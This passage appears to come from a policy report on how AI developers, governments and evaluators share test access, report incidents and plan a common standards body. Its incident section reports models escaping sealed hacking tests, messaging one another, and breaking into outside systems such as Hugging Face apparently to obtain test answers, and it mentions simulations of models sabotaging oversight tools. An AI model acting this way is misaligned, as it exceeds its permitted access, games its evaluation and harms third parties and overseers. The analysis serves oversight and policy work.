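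Governments have had access to models that OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer each other. NIST, the US standards agency, announced agreements under which its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. According to NIST, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period and gave the company their findings before the model's public release in December 2024.

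Britain's AISI has also tested three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simulations in which each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to weaken safeguards or plant faults in the tools used to oversee other models.

Independent evaluators can examine a company's reasoning as well as its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published it with a review by METR, an independent evaluation group that saw evidence omitted from the public version.

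| Tester | Access in these cases | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | It builds similar models and has its own research tools | It may profit from what it learns, exaggerate faults or trade favours |
| Government institute | Some models before release | It sells no competing model and can compare several developers | It may have little time, and companies may fear that regulators will see the results |
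| Independent evaluator | A company's risk report and some unpublished evidence | It can challenge the company's whole argument | It depends on the company for access, and nobody may have checked its own competence |

A government institute seems a better choice than a rival developer for testing unreleased models. A rival would learn about the model's abilities and perhaps its release date, which could also raise problems under competition law. This objection is much weaker for public models, because a rival can already buy access and study them.

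The institutes could still use rivals' expertise. For example, Anthropic could give the British institute a set of tests, and the institute could run them on OpenAI's next model without showing Anthropic the answers. OpenAI would benefit from a competitor's ideas while keeping its model secret. But the institute would need people who could interpret the results. In 2025, OpenAI's staff had to read Claude's responses to discover that their grader was misjudging them.

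## Reporting and responding to incidents that concern several developers

When an AI model has caused harm, its developer has to contain the damage and may have to notify the authorities. Other developers may also need to know, because their models or tests could fail in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum warned in a May 2026 brief that people often treat these tasks as one and then design arrangements that suit none of them.

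### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum compares the tasks as follows:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, usually before any harm | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
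| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Companies and regulators | The company's own teams and the people affected |

Suppose developer A discovers that a model it was testing has broken into a hospital's network. Within hours, A's engineers have to stop the model and tell the hospital which machines it reached. A regulator will want to know how serious the break-in was and how A will prevent another, which may take weeks to establish. Developers B and C need to know which part of A's test set-up failed, so that they can check their own, but they don't need the hospital's name.

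The Forum's main worry is that a duty to report shared findings would make companies less candid. An engineer at A who sees a model behave oddly can tell an engineer at B the same day, before either knows whether the behavior matters. If that message also counted as a report to a regulator, A's lawyers would want to read it first. They might block it, or cut the guesses about the cause, which B would probably find most useful.

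The Forum also objects to reporting deadlines that assume the company already knows the cause, because they produce premature, unreliable reports. It warns that a very broad definition of an incident produces so many reports that officials may miss the serious ones, and it therefore wants near-misses and minor anomalies to go through voluntary channels. It adds that an authority can't use reports if it lacks the staff to act on them.

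The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow definitions. Their argument is convincing for early hunches, but less so for near-misses, which regulators would then hear about only when a company chose to tell them. A law could instead require companies to report near-misses and bar regulators from penalising them for what they disclose.

### What the law requires

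California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, but none requires them to warn other developers.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What other developers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised, combined information in an annual state report, starting in 2027 |
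| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No individual warnings |
| The EU's AI Act, for the riskiest general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No individual warnings |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, gives more exact deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

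The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Developers could learn a lot from failures in which nobody was hurt, but the laws are least likely to cover these. Under California's law, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into a company's computers during a test and copies some data might not qualify. The EU's law exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

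California's office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security. Other developers are not on that list. If developers A and B reported similar failures in the same week, an official might well suspect that developer C had the same problem, but would have no duty to tell C.

Companies would write their reports less frankly if rivals might read them, which is a good reason not to forward the reports themselves. But an official could send every developer a sentence such as "check whether your test environments can reach the internet" without revealing who had reported what.

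### A scheme in which developers also inform each other

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a system in which developers would report to governments and to each other. Several of them were working at Google DeepMind. Who receives a piece of information would depend on its subject:

- **Development and deployment.** Only governments would learn about training methods, computing power, planned models and expected uses.
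- **Risks and harms.** Governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near-misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities.
- **Mitigations.** The same recipients would receive descriptions of safeguards, security standards and internal procedures, including cases where these had failed.

In the cybersecurity examples, a developer would tell only the government where its data centres are and which software it used in training. It would tell both the government and other developers if its model had entered a network without permission or found new flaws in cryptographic products.

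Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more capable. They offer no precise rule for such cases, and a company could use the uncertainty to keep its best safety work to itself.

Under a reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute information would receive any. In the earlier example of six companies, one that stayed silent would gain nothing, so it would do better to report something, even something trivial. But this rule seems wrong for emergencies, because a developer that contributes nothing may have the weakest safeguards and most need a warning. A better version might apply reciprocity to routine information and send urgent warnings to everyone.

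Companies may also hesitate to join before their rivals do. Kolt and colleagues suggest that each company could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. Governments would know who had sent each report, but other developers could receive anonymised versions. If the scheme became law, it could penalise false reports and include "safe harbours", which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report.

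The scheme sends much of the same information to regulators and competitors, which is close to the combination the Forum later warned against. Kolt and colleagues recognised part of this danger, noting that a company obliged to disclose its test results may test less rigorously. Safe harbours would reduce a company's fear of regulators and lawsuits, but not of journalists or customers.

They did not specify when a developer should report an incident, or whether its competitors should hear at the same time as the government. These are probably the most important details when a similar incident may be about to happen elsewhere.

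### How developers learned of the 2026 test failures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had done the same. OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident.

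OpenAI and Anthropic published enough dates to show who knew what:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that models had taken control of an internal software service and shut it down | JFrog, the software's maker, which OpenAI told about the flaw |
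| 11–13 July | The models compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the activity |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it with the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public, including Anthropic |
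| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its test records and found three incidents of its own | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic began notifying those affected | Its testing partner Irregular, and two of the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings | The public |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For four days it was investigating an attack from another AI company that did not yet know it was responsible.

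The longest delay was inside OpenAI. By 26 May, an internal team had seen models leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. After the alert of 27 June, staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. When OpenAI found the more serious compromise on 5 July, it fixed what it had found and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, models had escaped through a different flaw. OpenAI later acknowledged that the people in charge of incident response had not understood how significant the messages were, and that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

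Reporting deadlines depend on when a company realises that it has an incident. OpenAI announced its role two days after it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, which would meet even a 72-hour limit like New York's. If the 72 hours had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before the models compromised Hugging Face's systems. That alert is the kind of early warning that the Forum would leave to voluntary sharing, but a company is unlikely to share a warning that its own staff have judged unimportant.

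Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company responded to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had not noticed the intrusions.

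Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted this review and mentions no private warning. Both companies belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers hacking and autonomous behaviour, so it would have covered such a warning. OpenAI may have sent one without either company saying so. If it did not, Anthropic learned from a public announcement that its own tests might be attacking third parties.

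The causes also differed. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic therefore could not have learned what was wrong from the details of OpenAI's failure. Anthropic needed only a reason to look, which OpenAI could have given in a message that revealed nothing about its models.

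A public announcement reached people the Forum's channel would have missed. Outside testers needed to check their systems as much as the developers did, and a testing company that works for several developers could repeat the same mistake with each. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

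Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before each test, tell the model exactly what it may access, and monitor it as it works. If these organisations also test other companies' models, the practices could spread without any agreement between developers.

Outside review helped to uncover another incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that these records showed a fourth break-in, from January. OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess its models' behaviour. A reviewer that works with several developers can notice a pattern that each developer sees only in part, though confidentiality terms may limit what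 it can share among them.

A week after its public announcement, OpenAI said it was still finding accounts on other services that its models had used, and was informing the owners. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that those affected included a customer of the computing company Modal Labs. The incidents also added to calls for an agreed slowdown.

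### Deciding on a response beforehand

OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge the June alert while the test was running. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that frontier developers would similarly have to discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis, because each has a policy for preventing disasters but none knows what the others would do if prevention failed.

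Mengesha explains this "coordination gap" as a collective action problem. A company that prepares for emergencies bears the cost, while everyone benefits. Managers also have reason to avoid firm commitments, because vague plans give them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

To support the claim, Mengesha looks at the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They contain clear triggers, such as a level of capability at which a model must have stronger safeguards, and they name the people who decide. But they deal with each type of hazard separately and concentrate on what happens inside the company. Mengesha finds no triggers or procedures for four situations:

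- A cyberattack disrupts the safety systems of a biological laboratory.
- Criminals use large numbers of AI agents.
- A model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further.
- Vulnerable people suffer serious psychological harm from long use of a model.

Mengesha found one rule that depends on other developers' conduct. Anthropic had said that it could relax a required safeguard if another company reached the same capability level without such a safeguard. The rule lets rivals know in advance what Anthropic might do, as Mengesha recommends, but relaxing the safeguard makes the situation less safe.

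The evidence for the gap is thin. Mengesha reviews the policies in a few paragraphs and does not explain how they were selected or analysed. The source cited for Google DeepMind's policy is a Meta web page, and the one for Anthropic's policy dates from 2023. It is plausible that the policies say little about joint responses, but establishing this would require a careful comparison of current versions.

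Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would describe a set of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud computing companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and the participants would take part in regular exercises. For example, two developers might discover that they both plan to ask the same cloud company for emergency help, and that it could assist only one of them.

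Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it broke its promises. The bond would have to be large. If withdrawing a model would cost a company $100 million, a $20 million bond would not be enough to make it keep a promise to do so.

A registry might have helped in June, depending on how OpenAI had worded its plan. A promise to stop any test in which models moved through the company's network without permission would have given the on-call staff an instruction to follow. If the plan had instead promised to stop "dangerous" tests, the staff would still have had to judge whether this one was dangerous, and they would probably have made the same decision.

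Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out, or treat filing as sufficient preparation. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and companies or officials might try to influence its choice. Mengesha still argues that starting with an imperfect registry is better than waiting for a perfect one, and that it could begin with a few willing participants.

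The experiments Mengesha cites in favor of the registry support it less than they seem to. In them, players must jointly contribute enough to avert a disaster, and they stop cooperating when they don't know how much is enough. Companies would learn from a registry what their rivals intend to do, but not how close a disaster is, which is the uncertainty in those experiments. The registry may also create legal trouble, since competitors could learn something about future supply from a plan to delay a product. Restricting who can read the plans would reduce this problem, but also how much developers learn about each other.

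### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government.

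The public learned of the discoveries in stages. On 2 December, three US government cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings.

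The two companies still did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery. Both said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Publishing the methods would defeat those precautions. The companies gave no separate reason for withholding the dates, but the dates might reveal how long each had had a model with such abilities.

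Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous discoveries, and kept secret only those that affected cryptography in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature system and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company found a theoretical attack related to the newer post-quantum methods, which it showed to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

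There is a strong case for that secrecy. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Even after bringing the work forward by several years, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, even the name of an algorithm could help an attacker decide where to direct an AI model. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others with similar models may be able to find them too.

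Secrecy also caused confusion. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who understood the discoveries had promised not to discuss them, leaving everyone else to rely on fragments. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the two main types of encryption on the web were affected. Other specialists tried to infer the algorithm from the NSA's advice. Soghoian feared panic would lead organisations to replace their systems too hastily and cause failures.

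The timing made this worse because Anthropic had published its November result only two days before the government's warning, and many people confused the two. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement as part of a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm people after a week of mixed messages. If the companies had identified themselves on 2 December and explained that the November paper was unrelated, they could have prevented some of the confusion without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

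Neither company has said when it learned of the other's discovery, whether they compared results before going to the government, or whether any other frontier developer knows the details. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues proposed, all participating developers would receive evidence that a model could break cryptographic systems. That would help them prepare, but it would also give more people access to the most dangerous information.

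Other developers can protect their own systems by following the public advice, without knowing what the weaknesses are. Stopping their models from finding the same attacks is harder. A developer could make its model refuse all help with breaking widely used cryptography, but this would also hinder researchers who look for flaws to fix them. A government that knew the details could test each developer's model for the specific ability and reveal only whether the model succeeded. Even that result would be sensitive, because a developer whose model succeeded could search the test records to find out how.

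## Plans for a common standards body

Developers might accept tests for such sensitive abilities more readily from a permanent body they all trusted. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create one. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of their own, without the government supervision he had recommended.

### The proposals by Hassabis and Altman

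In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and it would have to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for signs of deception. They would begin with tests designed with the developers' advice and later write their own secret ones. Once the reviews had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could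 deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis wanted a majority of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The companies had a practical reason to want settled rules. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

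Sam Altman's proposed forum for certifying companies and countries was modeled instead on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Axios reports that the forum would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage, so a country that rejected its standards might lose access to both.

The difference matters for models that nobody intends to sell. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that control of the American market would not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own military. Altman's forum could address governments directly, but they would have to agree to it first. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no comparable way to measure what a model can do.

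### How a federal plan became a private one

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Hassabis's idea quickly won support from rivals, including Microsoft's chief executive, and that the Trump administration considered a similar independent regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the AI body too.

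That plan stalled. The heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, according to 李's Chinese account of reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

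Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that discussions had been under way for several weeks. He saw no need for an exemption from competition law (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI also said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

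On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed the talks on the record, but the name, functions and timetable came from unnamed sources and could easily have changed since.

### What the Authority would do

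李 lists four functions. The examples are invented.

- **Support outside tests before release.** The Authority could give testers a common method, so that a "low" biological risk would mean the same thing at every company.
- **Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents.** A rule could state that a model which reaches the internet without permission during a test has always caused a reportable incident. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rule when they let a hacking test continue in June.
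- **Specify how companies must carry out their voluntary promises.** In 2023 companies promised the White House to "work toward" sharing information. A specification could list which warnings a company must send, to whom, and within how many days.
- **Decide who is qualified to audit.** 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says that these standards would cover auditors of companies as well as of individual models.

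The third function could matter most, because vague wording was one of the main faults researchers found in the White House commitments. But precise commitments could still be weak, because the companies could specify exactly how to run a test and still leave each developer free to release a model that fails it.

### What the companies had not settled

The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already did some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group had not decided how to divide the work between the two bodies. If both tested the same model and got different results, its developer would be tempted to cite the more favourable one.

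The government centre's director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had dropped its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. A private tester might face less political pressure but more pressure from the companies that pay for it.

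Membership was also unsettled. The Authority would define which models needed assessment, but the group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of openly released models. These developers could come under its standards later if their models reached the threshold. It was unclear what would happen if one of them declined. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

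Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, a former science adviser to President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The mix suggests that the companies wanted a body acceptable to both parties. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were candidates for scientific adviser. Both are experts in AI risk, but the body they would advise would decide whether organisations like METR are qualified and set standards for OpenAI. Few people know enough about frontier models to do the job, and many of them have similar ties.

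### Progress by December 2026

The Authority apparently had not opened by early December. Meanwhile, the White House task force for dealing with AI companies had obtained promises that overlap with the Authority's work. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

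These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Meta and Nvidia joined in making them, although their leaders had opposed the earlier federal plan, which suggests that a few tasks with deadlines are easier to accept than a new regulator. However, the companies will be choosing auditors before the Authority has decided what makes an auditor qualified. If it later set demanding criteria, it might have to tell its own founders that the auditors they had hired did not qualify.

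### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. It examines these firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can't avoid this oversight by resigning, because non-members generally can't do business with the public.

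The SEC, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face similar demands for government review.

FINRA has often seemed lenient even with these powers. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokers "restricted" in the first year it could do so, though at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but it is still striking that FINRA labelled none. FINRA's former head of enforcement has also said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally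 than to comply.

That problem could be worse in AI. A $15 million fine would equal about two hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying a model by a month would be a much stronger penalty, but the Authority could impose a delay only if its members had agreed to obey or a law compelled them to. Courts would also have to decide whether competitors may lawfully impose such delays on one another.

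### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Nuclear power offers a model closer to the exchange of warnings between developers. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor saw the danger, but no clear warning reached operators at other plants. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

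The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. About every two years, INPO sends each American plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team watches the plant operate, interviews employees and reports to the plant's management. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating and discusses the results with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of them. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

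INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which could happen elsewhere, and sends recommendations to all operators. Its inspectors can later check whether a plant has acted on them. The Frontier Model Forum has no publicly known equivalent of these checks.

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal regulators also tightened their rules, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep expensive plants running.

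The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner did not solve the problems. Federal regulators shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe report on its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Peer criticism seems to have had more effect once a regulator had shown that it would act.

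Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the federal regulator had been inspecting the plant for years.

### How the AI plan compares

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law | All operators of American nuclear plants, under strong industry pressure | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders; wider membership undecided |
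| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | INPO's staff and visiting staff from other operators | Qualified outside auditors; its own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Poor ratings, pressure from other executives and higher insurance premiums | None announced |
| Confidential exchange of lessons | Not its main purpose | A central function | Incident-reporting rules planned; who would receive reports is unclear |
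| Government behind it | The SEC | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant | None at launch |

The Authority would resemble FINRA mainly in writing standards for an industry that pays for it. It would lack compulsory membership, known penalties and a government supervisor, which together give FINRA its power. Hassabis originally proposed supervision from the start and envisaged compulsory review later, so the private version is weaker in the most important respects.

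INPO is a more realistic model for a voluntary body, since it has relied heavily on reputation. However, most nuclear operators in 1979 had local monopolies on electricity, so one company gained little by learning another's weaknesses. AI developers sell competing products, so an inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn Anthropic's trade secrets. Professional inspectors without ties to a rival would solve that problem, but they would lack some of the up-to-date knowledge that developers' own employees have.

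AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster would harm them all. That fear could make the leading companies impatient with a careless member, but only if they know it is being careless. A confidential annual meeting where their chief executives compared audit results might be more useful than a new set of published principles.

### Would the leading companies write rules to suit themselves?

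The chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he said the dispute was over who writes the safeguards and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Companies that write the rules can favour themselves without bad intentions. Hassabis's list of good practices includes digitally watermarking AI-generated images. Google already has its own watermarking system, so a watermark rule would cost it little. Each founding company will tend to regard its own practices as responsible, and a standard that combines three companies' practices could be expensive for a fourth. If a required set of tests cost $20 million, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, but 40% of a smaller company's annual revenue of $50 million.

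The rules could also be too easy on the founders. If all three must agree, the least prepared can refuse any standard it doesn't already meet. Such a standard could still exclude newcomers if it required a lot of paperwork, even if it did little for safety.

Hassabis has partly answered these objections. His plan would exempt start-ups and academic researchers whose models are below the frontier, let any organisation qualify through its models' scores, and put independent experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board. He told Axios that being tested would bring prestige. These features would help smaller developers, but a company that had just reached the frontier would face the full cost when it could perhaps least afford it. Nobody has said whether the private Authority would keep the majority of independent board members he proposed.

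In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former officials and policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a good board is enough. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry representatives, yet concerns persist that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers, and an AI auditor whose client can replace it would face the same risk.

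They propose that only funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would fund shared testing equipment and software, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Under the reported plan, by contrast, the companies themselves are creating the body that will set the standards.

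Nguyen and colleagues also warn that such a body would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. They recommend deciding in advance which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. Evaluators would have to admit that their early results were uncertain, since there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's testing and monitoring processes instead of one version of a model that may soon change.

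### Would self-regulation displace law?

Politicians may feel less pressure to pass a law once an industry appears to be policing itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. In 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

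The founders say they want legislation too. Lehane cited airlines as an industry where competitors help one another with safety, and said that OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks: "Whatever we can get through." Axios reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described outside testing as a way to develop standards that could "feed into policy". On this view, the Authority would try out methods that a legislature could later adopt, which seems sensible while little is known about how to test these models.

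OpenAI's support for legislation is conditional, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint the company published in June, which proposes a federal law that would adopt the main provisions of state AI laws and then override those laws. If Congress passed a weak version and left the details to an industry body, developers could have fewer legal duties than California and New York already impose.

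By December, members of Congress had written stricter proposals despite the prospect of a private body. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, would rely on independent organisations to verify developers' claims. The Authority's standards for auditors could be useful under either bill, as long as the regulator could reject them. But none of the bills had become law, so it is too early to tell whether the Authority would help or hurt their chances.

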